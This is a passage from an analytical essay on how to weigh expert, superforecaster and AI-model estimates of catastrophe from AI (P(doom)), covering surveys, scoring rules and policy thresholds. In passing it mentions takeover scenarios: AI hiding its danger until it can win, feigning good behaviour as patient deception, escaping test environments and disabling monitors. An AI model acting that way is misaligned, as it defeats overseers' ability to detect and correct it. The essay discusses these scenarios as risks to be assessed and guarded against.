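These numbers are rough. The survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues the team drew on. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median date for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while for an even chance that AI can automate every occupation it was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be hardly any later than the first, but it was 56 years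 later. Because the group's answers about timing are so inconsistent, its estimates of extinction risk shouldn't be treated as accurate to within a few percentage points.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those who received the invitation. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool and tends to think that it won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees future AI as more like a new species and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

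Because the answers cluster together, a survey of a thousand researchers contains far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Someone who changed their mind about whether AI is a tool would probably change several other answers too. The answers that cluster also seem to be mostly predictions. Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy and found that both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

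### Whether to give way

Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly, and one calculates that each owes £43 while the other calculates £45. Many philosophers hold the conciliatory view that both should now be much less sure of their answers. Others hold the steadfast view that whoever added correctly may stick to their answer, because the figures on the bill support it.

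Someone who is 95% sure of doom would drop to 52.5% if they gave equal weight to their own estimate and the median researcher's 10%. To stay above 90%, they would have to give their own estimate more than 94% of the weight. A sceptic at 1% who gave equal weight to their own estimate and the median researcher's would rise only to 5.5%.

Someone who remains confident of catastrophe despite this disagreement needs a reason, apart from the disputed argument itself, to think the others are worse judges. One possible reason is that most of them haven't studied the argument. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and the least concerned people knew the least about such concepts. This is a fair reason to give less weight to a typical researcher's estimate, whether it is 1% or 25%, but not to ignore Christiano, Ngo or Pope, who know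 the argument thoroughly and are still far below 95%. The correlation between knowledge and concern is also hard to interpret, because worried people may read more about the subject. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning.

Yudkowsky replied to Englander that a doomed world would contain optimists too, but this explains only why some exist. A survey also measures how common they are, which might well depend on whether the danger is real. Suppose there is a 90% chance that researchers would be as relaxed as they are if AI isn't going to kill us, and a 60% chance if it is. Someone who starts out 95% sure that AI will kill us should then drop to 93%. If the 60% is instead 20%, because experts would probably recognise such a great danger in their own field, that person should drop to 81%.

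So Yudkowsky can mostly disregard the survey only if he believes that AI researchers would probably miss the danger even if it were real. He has some reason to believe this, since experts have sometimes been slow to accept that their own work was harmful, and these experts are paid to make AI more capable. But it is another claim about human behaviour that might be wrong, and he needs it to be nearly right to stay at 95%. The same reasoning applies to the rise in the median from 5% to 10%, which is slight evidence of danger, provided that alarm would have been less likely to spread if AI were safe.

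### Who looks for the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that readers see an unrepresentative sample of the possible arguments about AI, because people have put much more effort into finding arguments for doom than against it. He also thinks that people in the communities that discuss the subject face social pressure to agree.

Nine clever arguments for doom are difficult to evaluate without knowing how hard people looked for them, and whether anyone looked as hard for arguments on the other side. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin out of your sight and reports only the heads, nine reports tell you almost nothing about whether the coin is fair unless you know how many times they tossed it.

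An argument's origin doesn't affect its soundness, but it can affect how sound the argument looks when its steps depend on judgement, as several steps of the doom argument do. People judge such steps against the best objections they have heard, so the steps will look firmer than they are if nobody has spent years developing objections. This matters less for a simple argument such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which would be just as good if he had badly wanted that result.

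The social pressure is harder to demonstrate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard chose the range from 40% to 60% before anyone had spoken. At a 2026 summit for leading people in existential risk, the median among 59 attendees was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Both figures are well above the researchers' 10%. But worried people are more likely to attend such events, so the figures could be high without any social pressure. The pressure may work mainly through who stays. Newcomers who find the arguments weak will probably leave, and the remaining group will agree more than the original one did.

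Other researchers have incentives to understate the risk. AI companies pay high salaries to people who build the technology, and few academics want to conclude that their life's work may kill everyone. When Field asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, industry respondents averaged 3.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship, so the exact averages mean little. Each group's opinion suits its job, so we can't use incentives to judge which group is right.

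Sempere's complaint is also somewhat weaker now, because readers can find strong objections to the doom argument in long criticisms by Grace, Thorstad, Belrose and Pope. A reader should still ask whether a community, whether an AI company or a safety workshop, would have noticed and repeated a good argument for the opposite conclusion.

Asking the people who know the subject best doesn't remove the filter. Most people who know a lot about astrology believe in it, but that gives no one else a reason to believe in it. When most volcanologists say volcanoes are dangerous, that is strong evidence, because they have earned trust by making predictions that other people could check.

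### The 2022 tournament and the paired study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 for experts on existential risks and for "superforecasters", who had an exceptional record on questions that resolve within a few years. Participants forecast dozens of short-term events as well as the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another.

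In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction through AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Very few experts or superforecasters gave estimates near 90%.

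The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), and the other eleven were concerned domain experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) puts the median chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, a more than 150-fold difference. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

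The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty, which suggests that a few years of evidence may not settle the dispute. But the institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, and many of them had probably already heard the main arguments. Undecided people might have changed their views more.

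Over a longer period the two sides were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' 30% is higher than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe partly because it covers a broader set of outcomes, as well as a longer period. Still, the gap suggests that many sceptics were more confident that AI will take a long time to become dangerous than that it is safe. Their 0.12% could therefore be too low if AI improves faster than they expected.

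### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute put new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026 through its current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 5% by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

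Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for the same year. The larger panel counted a million deaths, great damage to democracy or privacy, or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a bad enough computer virus might cause losses that large. A headline that says experts fear an AI "catastrophe" could be based on either panel.

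In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their median forecasts of the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, which were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When the models assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than they expected, their estimates for 2030 rose by about 40%.

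| Who | Asked in | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | none | 10% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| Paired study, concerned | 2023 | existential catastrophe through AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Paired study, sceptics | 2023 | existential catastrophe through AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
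| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO's AI models | 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |

The case for taking AI forecasts seriously is that AI models have become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems probably now match the best human forecasters on a standard set of questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, arguing that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and that the test left this out.

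Even if AI models have caught up with human forecasters, they have done so on questions that are resolved soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans at ordinary forecasting, but says researchers still need to learn how this success decays on other kinds of question. Whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 is far from an ordinary forecasting question. The models have also learned from human writing, which includes many estimates of this risk, so their 12.3% isn't independent of human opinion.

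AIRO and LEAP improve on a bare P(doom) by also covering smaller disasters. Harford points out that we can observe these, and that they may tell us something about the larger ones. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. In time we'll know who was closest. A good record on such events would be a reason to trust someone's judgement about accidents and cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to trust their judgement about takeover, because some pessimists expect a dangerous AI to cause no trouble until it can win.

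### Good at predicting what?

Many forecasters have done badly at predicting the speed of AI progress, a subject closely related to the risk of AI catastrophe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

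Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters didn't expect AI to have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours until the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. The median researcher in Grace's 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

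Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different set of forecasts and found that the medians were mostly close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The medians were nearly thirteen points too low on a test of simple computer use and twenty points too low on one of hacking skill. Todd's misses also represent fewer separate errors than they appear to. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, and that he had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because the new trend continued, a forecaster who got that single question wrong would have been too low on nearly every benchmark.

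This record counts against the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, but it doesn't show that high estimates are right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if it came. Their estimate of extinction through superintelligence is then 1%. If the progress of 2026 persuades them to raise the first figure to 60%, their estimate rises to 12%. It can't go above 20% unless they also change their mind about what a superintelligence would do, which Todd's scoring doesn't test.

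The LEAP experts' answers have the same structure. The median expert's estimate rises from 2% in the slow future to only 10% in the rapid one. The outcome they were estimating differs slightly from the one that worries Soares, since an AI could take permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity. Even allowing for that, admitting to having been completely wrong about the speed of progress would not by itself bring an expert close to 90%.

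Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting its effects. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. People who badly underestimated AI's skill at mathematics could still judge correctly how slowly the economy would respond. Pessimists may be right that a takeover wouldn't have to wait for companies to rewrite their procedures, but a good record of predicting AI's results on mathematics benchmarks is little help in judging this, because that depends on how capability turns into power over the world.

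*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by people worried about catastrophe, turned out to be one of the most accurate forecasts. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Its writers therefore deserve more weight than the superforecasters on when powerful AI will arrive. Nobody, including them, has a comparable record of predicting what such AI will do to people. Company leaders have a good forecasting record partly because they see unreleased models and decide what to build next, but this gives them little insight into whether those models could one day escape their control.

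A commenter on Hanania's article noted that some optimistic forecasters are probably counting on governments to ban or restrict AI, which further complicates comparing forecasts of disaster with the doom argument. If so, these forecasters may give a low estimate and still think that unrestricted development would be very dangerous. Citing such an estimate as a reason not to regulate AI would misread it.

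### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should disregard all these percentages. They first made the case in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

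Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro might have looked unique in 2015, but it would also have been an example of a failed negotiation and of a country withdrawing from an agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think that AI is much harder to match to past cases. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of one.

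The second way is to calculate the risk from a well-supported model. Sherlock Holmes can give the exact odds of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using physics and observations. Nobody has an equally trustworthy theory of how AI will develop.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can show that a forecaster is good at this kind of question, because there are no past results to score. They compare such estimates to an announcement that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would take that number seriously without seeing the evidence behind it, and expressing a guess as a number makes it look better supported than it is.

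They are right about all three, and the wide range of expert estimates supports them. But an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. If we reject Soares's 90% because it has no reference class, we have to reject the sceptics' 0.12% for the same reason, which leaves us with no number. The alien example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because we already have good reason to think a landing unlikely, whereas several rich companies say they are trying to build the kind of AI in question.

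Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't claim that the risk is low, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers its work extremely valuable. Their principle is serious but harder to apply than they suggest. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone to the consequences, and its belief that the system is safe may be just as controversial, so a government that does nothing is in effect acting on a controversial belief too.

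Officials could meet much of the objection by relying on reasons instead of percentages. They can ask whether a model has broken out of its test environment, whether its developer can detect such behaviour, and what would happen if the developer were wrong. Others can check the answers in a way they can't check a P(doom). Those answers might justify requiring outside tests or better monitoring even if people disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 20%. This approach doesn't support a claim of 95%, because its supporters would still have to show why every serious alternative is so unlikely.

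## What overconfidence costs

Saying 95% when the evidence supports 70% does harm in several ways, even though doom is more likely than not at either number. Some of these harms follow from arithmetic, while the evidence for others is mostly anecdotal. Giving too low a number also does harm.

### Accuracy

Forecasters often grade predictions with the logarithmic score. If you gave probability f to what actually happened, your loss is −ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm and a smaller loss is better. Someone who says 99% loses only 0.01 if the event happens, but 4.6 if it doesn't. If the evidence supports 70%, the expected loss from saying 99% is:

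0.7 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39

If the evidence supports a 70% chance of catastrophe, then under the logarithmic scoring rule, where lower is better, saying 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, saying 50% has one of 0.69, and saying 99% has one of 1.39. A person who claims near-certainty should therefore expect a worse score than someone who says fifty-fifty. The same applies to sceptics, since saying 1% when the evidence supports 30% also has an expected loss of 1.39.

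*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, the total score measures the probability the forecaster assigned to the full set of actual outcomes. Suppose someone makes ten independent predictions and seven come true. If they said 99% each time, they gave those results a chance of about one in a million. If they said 70%, they gave them a chance of about one in 450.

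*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) proves that when an event is more likely than not, the logarithmic score penalises overstating its probability more than understating it by the same amount. If the evidence supports 70%, a forecast of 90% therefore gets a worse expected score than a forecast of 50%. But the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, penalises those two errors equally, and the less common spherical score penalises the overstatement less. Whether overconfidence carries an extra penalty therefore depends on the score, although 70% is the best forecast under all three.

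Forecasters normally learn from bad scores. But nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, so forecasters can only be marked down for predicting an extinction that doesn't happen. This protects optimists more than pessimists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% every year will have an excellent record for as long as humanity survives, whether or not the danger is real.

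An ordinary track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the other forecaster is better. But a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite loss. Forecasters who are unsure about a small risk therefore have a reason to report the high end of their range. This might explain why someone says 1% instead of one in a million, but it can't explain an estimate of 95%.

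*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Two teams of forecasters with good records each predict the other team's median answer, so they can be scored within days instead of decades. The method gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for mistakes that both teams share.

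### Learning more slowly

A 99% credence in doom means odds of 99 to 1, so to return to even odds you need evidence that is 99 times as likely if doom isn't coming as if it is. From 90%, evidence nine times as likely is enough. A result twice as likely if doom isn't coming lowers 90% to 82%, but 99% only to 98%.

If someone's 99% confidence in doom is justified, modest evidence against it should barely change their mind. But suppose they should have started at 70%. Evidence that is seven-thirds as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one would then have brought them to 50%. Because they started at 99%, it brings them only to 98%, and they keep acting as though they were nearly sure when the evidence is evenly balanced. Extreme sceptics have the same problem. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's paired study, whose median forecast was 0.12%, would need evidence more than 800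 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one to reach even odds.

It is harder to show that the people with the highest estimates actually learn the slowest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with rewards for sharing good arguments, didn't materially change the estimates of either the specialists or the superforecasters. But few of them gave estimates near 90%, so extreme confidence in doom can't explain why their estimates barely changed.

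### Choosing a strategy

Overconfidence can also lead someone to back the wrong plan. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. The first tests AI systems and repairs their faults. If AI would otherwise destroy humanity, this project has a 5% chance of preventing that, and if AI would have been safe, it does no harm. The second campaigns for an enforced worldwide halt to AI development. If AI would otherwise destroy humanity, the campaign has a 10% chance of preventing that. But if AI would have been safe, it has a 12% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, such as a permanent tyranny that grows out of enforcing the halt. These numbers are invented to show how the better choice can depend on P(doom).

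| P(doom) if the donor does nothing | Testing lowers the chance of disaster by | The halt lowers the chance of disaster by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | −1 point (it adds to the danger) |
| 70% | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 95% | 4.8 points | 8.9 points |

The halt becomes a better choice than testing when the probability of catastrophe reaches about 71%. A donor who feels 95% sure when the evidence supports 50% will choose the halt and lose 3.5 points of safety. Underconfidence is slightly worse here, because a donor who says 50% to sound moderate when the evidence supports 95% will choose testing and lose about four points.

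Dropping a line of work also means losing the evidence it would have produced. If a new safety method could cut the chance of doom by ten percentage points and you give it a 20% chance of working, the expected benefit of trying it is two points. If you give it a 1% chance, the expected benefit is a tenth of a point and almost any other project looks better, so nobody runs the trial that could have shown that 1% was too low.

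Confident sceptics can also end up abandoning safety research. In a comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, fergusq argued that safety research has no measurable effect on the risk because AGI doesn't exist yet and nobody can study it. He also thinks current language models aren't a step towards it. So he would stop funding much the same work as a pessimist who thinks AGI is close and the research is hopeless.

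It is unclear how often this happens. MIRI puts most of its hope in a temporary ban, but such a ban could be the right choice even at a much lower P(doom) than Soares's, especially if it is less dangerous than the one in the example.

### Credibility with outsiders

A very high forecast that fails can ruin a forecaster's reputation. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be an alarmist whose 95% predictions come true only 20% of the time. If the forecaster predicts a 95% chance of disaster by a certain date and nothing happens, the official should lower the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated from 50% to about 6%. If the forecaster had said 10% instead, the same outcome would have done very little damage to their reputation.

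Yarrow Bouchard reasoned this way in the comments on Chappell's essay, citing past mistakes about when AGI would arrive and about the dangers of other technology as a reason to distrust the most influential thinker on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Soares mostly avoids the risk of losing trust this way because his forecasts are either conditional or set no early deadline, but for the same reason they can't earn him much trust.

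The economist Noah Smith made a broader complaint in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, a March 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. He says that Yudkowsky and his allies have achieved nothing in policy, and that the more clearly they explain their beliefs, the less likely officials are to act. He thinks governments don't take drastic action against things that have never happened. People had warned for years that someone might fly a plane into a building before it happened, and American officials didn't monitor purchases of explosive fertiliser until Timothy McVeigh had used it in a bomb. When Smith talks to people in Washington, he says, they first ask, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?" He would start by warning them that someone could use today's AI agents to make a biological weapon, and bring up superintelligence only after that warning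 had persuaded them.

Shapira didn't deny that this might work better with some officials, but said he concentrates on raising people's P(doom) because he doesn't see how good policy could come from people who think the danger is small. He added that some people in Washington support MIRI's message, and that others agree with it but aren't yet comfortable saying so in public.

Smith was speaking from his own conversations, and Shapira admitted that he doesn't really talk to people in Washington. Neither cited an experiment, such as giving similar audiences the same argument with a P(doom) of either 10% or 95% and seeing which version persuaded more people. Smith also objects mainly to the subject rather than the number. He said his complaint would apply even if Yudkowsky were completely right, so a speaker who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of killing everyone would meet the same resistance.

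"Nothing" is also hard to reconcile with the attention the book received. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that it was an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. But this attention is not the same as legislation, and much of the recent alarm followed the summer's incidents. That fits Smith's view that people take a big danger seriously only after a small version of it has happened.

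Some hostility to warnings about AI has causes other than the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives have promoted much of the recent criticism, and that this criticism has influenced politicians and the White House. He accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism too. An official who dislikes "the Yudkowsky people" may therefore be reacting to their forecasts or to what their opponents have said about them.

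Choosing a number for its effect is riskier than sincerely holding an extreme one. A commenter on Chappell's earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* noted that people handle small probabilities badly, which gives campaigners an incentive to push their guesses slightly higher. The commenter said this could be seen as manipulation or as a helpful nudge. Either way, inflating an estimate would give officials a reason to discount every other figure from the same source.

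### Deference inside a community

Confident people can also change what those around them believe. Suppose one member of a group of twenty puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, and each of the others would say 30% if asked alone. The average is 33%. If the other nineteen all move halfway towards the confident member, the average rises to 64%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. An outsider who takes the 64% as the judgement of twenty people is mostly getting one person's opinion. The confident member may also mistake the agreement for independent support.

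Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this happens among people who work on AI safety. They describe the community as somewhat insular and say that claiming a high P(doom) seems to have become a way for members to show their identity and commitment. They base this on observation rather than measurement, and there is some evidence against the strongest version of it. The median estimate at the 2026 summit of leading people in existential risk was 25%, so most attendees had not adopted Soares's figure. Christiano, Ngo and Pope have also disagreed with Yudkowsky in public and at length.

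Your own evaluation of an argument may be wrong, as David Mathers argued in the discussion of Chappell's essay, so some deference is sensible. This justifies moving your estimate towards those of well-informed people in general, including people who give low probabilities, but not moving it furthest towards whoever sounds most certain.

### The costs of too little confidence

If the evidence supports 95% but someone says 10% because it sounds respectable, their expected logarithmic loss is 2.19, compared with 0.20 if they had said 95%. This is a bigger mistake than saying 99% when the evidence supports 70%, but it may attract less criticism because a moderate number sounds careful.

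Yudkowsky told Englander that people must be able to notice when things are dire. We can test a method of judging doom claims by working out what estimate it would give if catastrophe really were 95% likely. One such method is never to go above 30% while experts disagree. This guards against overconfidence, but it would also prevent people from recognising an emergency. Some experts would probably disagree even when catastrophe was 95% likely, so anyone following the rule would stay at or below 30% until the catastrophe happened.

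The test doesn't show that we are in such a world, and pessimists have to apply it to the opposite case too. They should ask what they would conclude using their method if AI were safe. If they would interpret ten years of good behaviour as patient deception, they could never discover that AI was safe.

Smith now thinks his estimate was too low. He had put the chance of human extinction at 0.1%, and says he might have given 1% for the collapse of civilisation. By March 2026 he put the chance of one or the other at about 10%. Going from 1% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 11. He changed his mind because of a danger he had neglected, that AI agents would obediently carry out long tasks, such as designing a virus, for people who want to kill everyone. His earlier number was low partly because he had considered only the scenario that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had told him to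 think about, in which superintelligence kills us. Smith says he still thinks that is unlikely.

The new figure isn't very solid either. Smith says he asked several AI models for estimates, which began at about 1.5%, and "badgered" the models until the estimates reached 10%. Estimates that rise under this kind of pressure are weak evidence about the danger.

### Does a small probability already justify precaution?

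People can prepare for a disaster without believing it is likely. An engineer designs a bridge to hold more weight than she expects it to carry. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell writes that he would trust any particular nuclear reactor to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but would still want it to have safety engineers. He estimates the chance of a global existential catastrophe this century at about 1%, and he calls his numbers basically made up.

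Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that if you are 99% sure of a theory on which AI is harmless, the remaining 1% can matter more to your decision, because much more is at stake if the theory is wrong. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of over 80 million lives. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average. Chappell doesn't conclude that people should spend nearly everything on preventing extinction. In a 2026 essay, he calls for urgent research and precautions, on the grounds that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years and nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.

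The programmer Casey Muratori defends an even lower threshold without offering a P(doom) of his own. In *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, he asks Shapira whether he would drive to work in a car with a 0.1% chance of crashing, if a crash would destroy the Earth. Shapira says he wouldn't. At that risk each day, the chance of destroying the Earth would reach 22% over 250 working days. But Shapira could get to work another way, so he would lose little by giving up the car. Giving up advanced AI could mean losing medicines that would save millions of people, so we need to compare the risk with what we would lose by avoiding it.

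In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad (2025) objects to resting such large conclusions on small probabilities. He is mainly criticising longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our highest priorities. Its defenders often rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay low for a very long time. Thorstad says that this is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Some defenders reply that the hypothesis only needs a "nontrivial" chance of being true, because the future could contain so many people. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, supposes there is a 0.01% chance that 10⁵² happy people could exist, which still gives an expected 10⁴⁸ people.

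Thorstad answers that anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. Nobody should give that a 1% chance, and it would be silly to reply by inventing a kind dictator to balance her. Competing hypotheses about the future can't all be true, so most of them must be very improbable. Assigning 1% repeatedly also makes an argument much less likely to hold. If it needs three assumptions, each with a 1% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

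Chappell replied under Thorstad's post that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and require everyone else to argue against it. Even an unlikely risk can justify precautions, which is why people insure against house fires.

Thorstad is right that high stakes can't replace evidence. But Chappell's 1% figure for AI has some evidence behind it, because companies are trying to build superintelligence and their models have already broken into real systems. Nobody has comparable evidence about Carol. The eight billion people alive now are also enough to make the case for basic precautions, without counting 10⁵² future people. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against people who use tiny probabilities and vast future populations to outweigh every other good cause.

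*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* discusses earlier work arguing that a high P(doom) can, surprisingly, weaken the case for action. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and nobody can lower it permanently, surviving this century gains humanity four more centuries on average. If the risk is 90%, surviving gains only about eleven years. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion by arguing that AI is a danger we need to get past only once, but that argument requires a version of the time of perils hypothesis.

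Fergusq raised a different problem with the 1% argument. Even if the risk is real, a precaution that doesn't reduce it is worth nothing.

### Decisions that depend on the number

Cost and effectiveness together show when the exact number matters. A precaution is worth taking, if we care about average results, when

P(doom) × r > c

where r is the share of the risk that it removes and c is its cost, as a fraction of what doom would destroy. Suppose outside testing of new models removes 2% of the risk and costs 0.01%. It is then worth having whenever P(doom) is above 0.5%, so people at 1%, 10% and 95% should all support it. Now suppose a long worldwide halt removes 80% of the risk, but the lost benefits and the dangers of enforcing it cost 30%. The halt is worthwhile only above 37.5%. Someone at 10% should oppose it, and someone at 95% should support it. A disagreement about P(doom) affects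 a decision only if the threshold lies between the two estimates.

| Decision | At 10% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Require outside tests and reports of serious incidents | worth it | worth it, but far from enough |
| Pay for research on detecting misaligned goals | worth it | worth it, unless it is almost certain to fail |
| Prepare inspections that would make a halt possible | worth it | urgent |
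| Stop developing more powerful AI for decades | depends on how much the halt would cost | probably worth it, even at a very high cost |
| Risk a war to stop a country that refuses to halt | very hard to justify | possibly justified, if the war would prevent doom |

Smith and Shapira found that they agreed more than either expected. Shapira's P(doom) is about 50%, and both thought that the difference between 10% and 50% hardly affects which direction policy should move now. Smith added that they probably wouldn't promote the same policies. These two claims are consistent because current safeguards are so limited that both men want stronger ones. They would disagree only when the next step became expensive.

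The agreement may be less complete when someone puts the risk at 95%. That person might think voluntary tests do more harm than good, because they reassure the public while companies continue towards a disaster the tests can't prevent. Someone at 10% could see the same tests as a useful first step. Both could still support a test with a consequence fixed in advance, such as pausing training if a model tries to disable its monitors, though they would disagree about how soon and how often a pause would be needed.
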